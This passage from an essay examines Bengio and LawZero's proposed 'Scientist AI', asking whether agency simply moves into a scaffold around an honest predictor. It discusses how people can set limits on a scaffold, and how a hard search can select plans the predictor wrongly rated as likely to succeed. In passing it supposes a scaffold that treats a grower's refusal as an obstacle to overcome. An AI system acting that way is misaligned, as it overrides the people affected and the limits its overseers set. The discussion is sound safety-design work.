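Much of the design has not been built yet. Bengio and colleagues state what the sorting process must achieve, but they have no finished algorithm for it. Their arguments about accuracy assume plenty of data and computing power, and they leave the safety of scaffolds that act in the world to later work. LawZero says it is still building the system. In April 2026, Bengio told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the next year or two would require a lot of engineering. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, but a version as large as the leading models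 would cost billions.

### Has the agency only moved?

A critic can reply that the Scientist AI still contains an agent elsewhere in the system. A scaffold could query the predictor for the most informative test, order that test, record the result, and repeat this until one answer is 95 per cent likely. Such a scaffold is goal-directed. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes an agent as having goals, a persistent memory and something that works out courses of action. The scaffold has all three if we count the predictor as part of it.

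Bengio agrees that people can build an agent this way. He told Wiblin that you can use an honest predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal, and choose actions accordingly. Ordinary AI agents have a similar structure, since they too combine a model with a scaffold.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something is an agent depends partly on where we draw its boundary. If the boundary contains only the predictor, we may find no agent. If we include the scaffold, we find one, and if we include Marta as well, we have a scientist with a complicated instrument. This helps to explain why the two sides seem to misunderstand each other, but it doesn't settle whether the arrangement is better than an ordinary agent. That depends on what changes when persistence and prediction come from separate parts.

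The same desire that gets Marta up at three in the morning may also make her read a smudged label as the one she was hoping for. In the Scientist AI, the scaffold would provide the persistence and the predictor would assess the evidence. If training has gone as planned, the predictor would not be biased towards any answer, however long the scaffold kept querying it. Tycho Brahe achieved a similar separation by force of character when he kept his hopes for his own system out of his measurements.

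When a scaffold supplies the persistence, people can also set and inspect its limits. A programmer can allow 300 tries, end the search in October, and permit tests only in orchards whose owners have agreed. Marta can set herself the same limits, but she may break them when she feels close to an answer. A program that resumes its search after every obstacle is much less worrying if a grower's refusal counts as a limit on the search rather than an obstacle to overcome.

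These advantages depend on people being able to predict a scaffold's behaviour from its code, which they can't do with Agon or Station. Agon's developers deliberately let a language model with written instructions decide what happens next, instead of fixed code. Station's supervisor is also a language model. Anyone can read its instructions, but that isn't enough to predict when it will let an agent change course. So the evidence that scaffolds can supply persistence comes from systems that don't cleanly separate persistence from judgement.

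Separation could also fail when the scaffold searches hard for a good plan. Suppose the predictor assesses 10,000 nearly hopeless plans and mistakenly gives ten of them a 90 per cent chance of success. A scaffold that picks the plan with the highest estimate will pick one of those ten. The predictor has no wish to mislead anyone and rarely makes such mistakes, but the search will usually select them. More tests of the chosen plan would help, as would a rule against relying on a single estimate.

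The critic may then say that the person who asks the questions is now the one who wants to find out. This seems right for the systems that exist or have been described in detail. Sun and colleagues let people decide which results matter, kkanbu's taste came from a researcher, and Du and Chung gave Station its questions. But a person can give a system a question once and then leave, whereas Marta has had to keep wanting an answer to hers for four summers.

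How much this saves depends on who asks. If Victor told a scaffold to find out how phone masts kill olive trees, the predictor could give a low probability that they do. A badly designed scaffold might still use all 300 tries on masts, because that was the question. A better one would show Victor the low probability and prompt him to choose whether to investigate what was killing the trees instead. He would have to want the answer enough to say yes.
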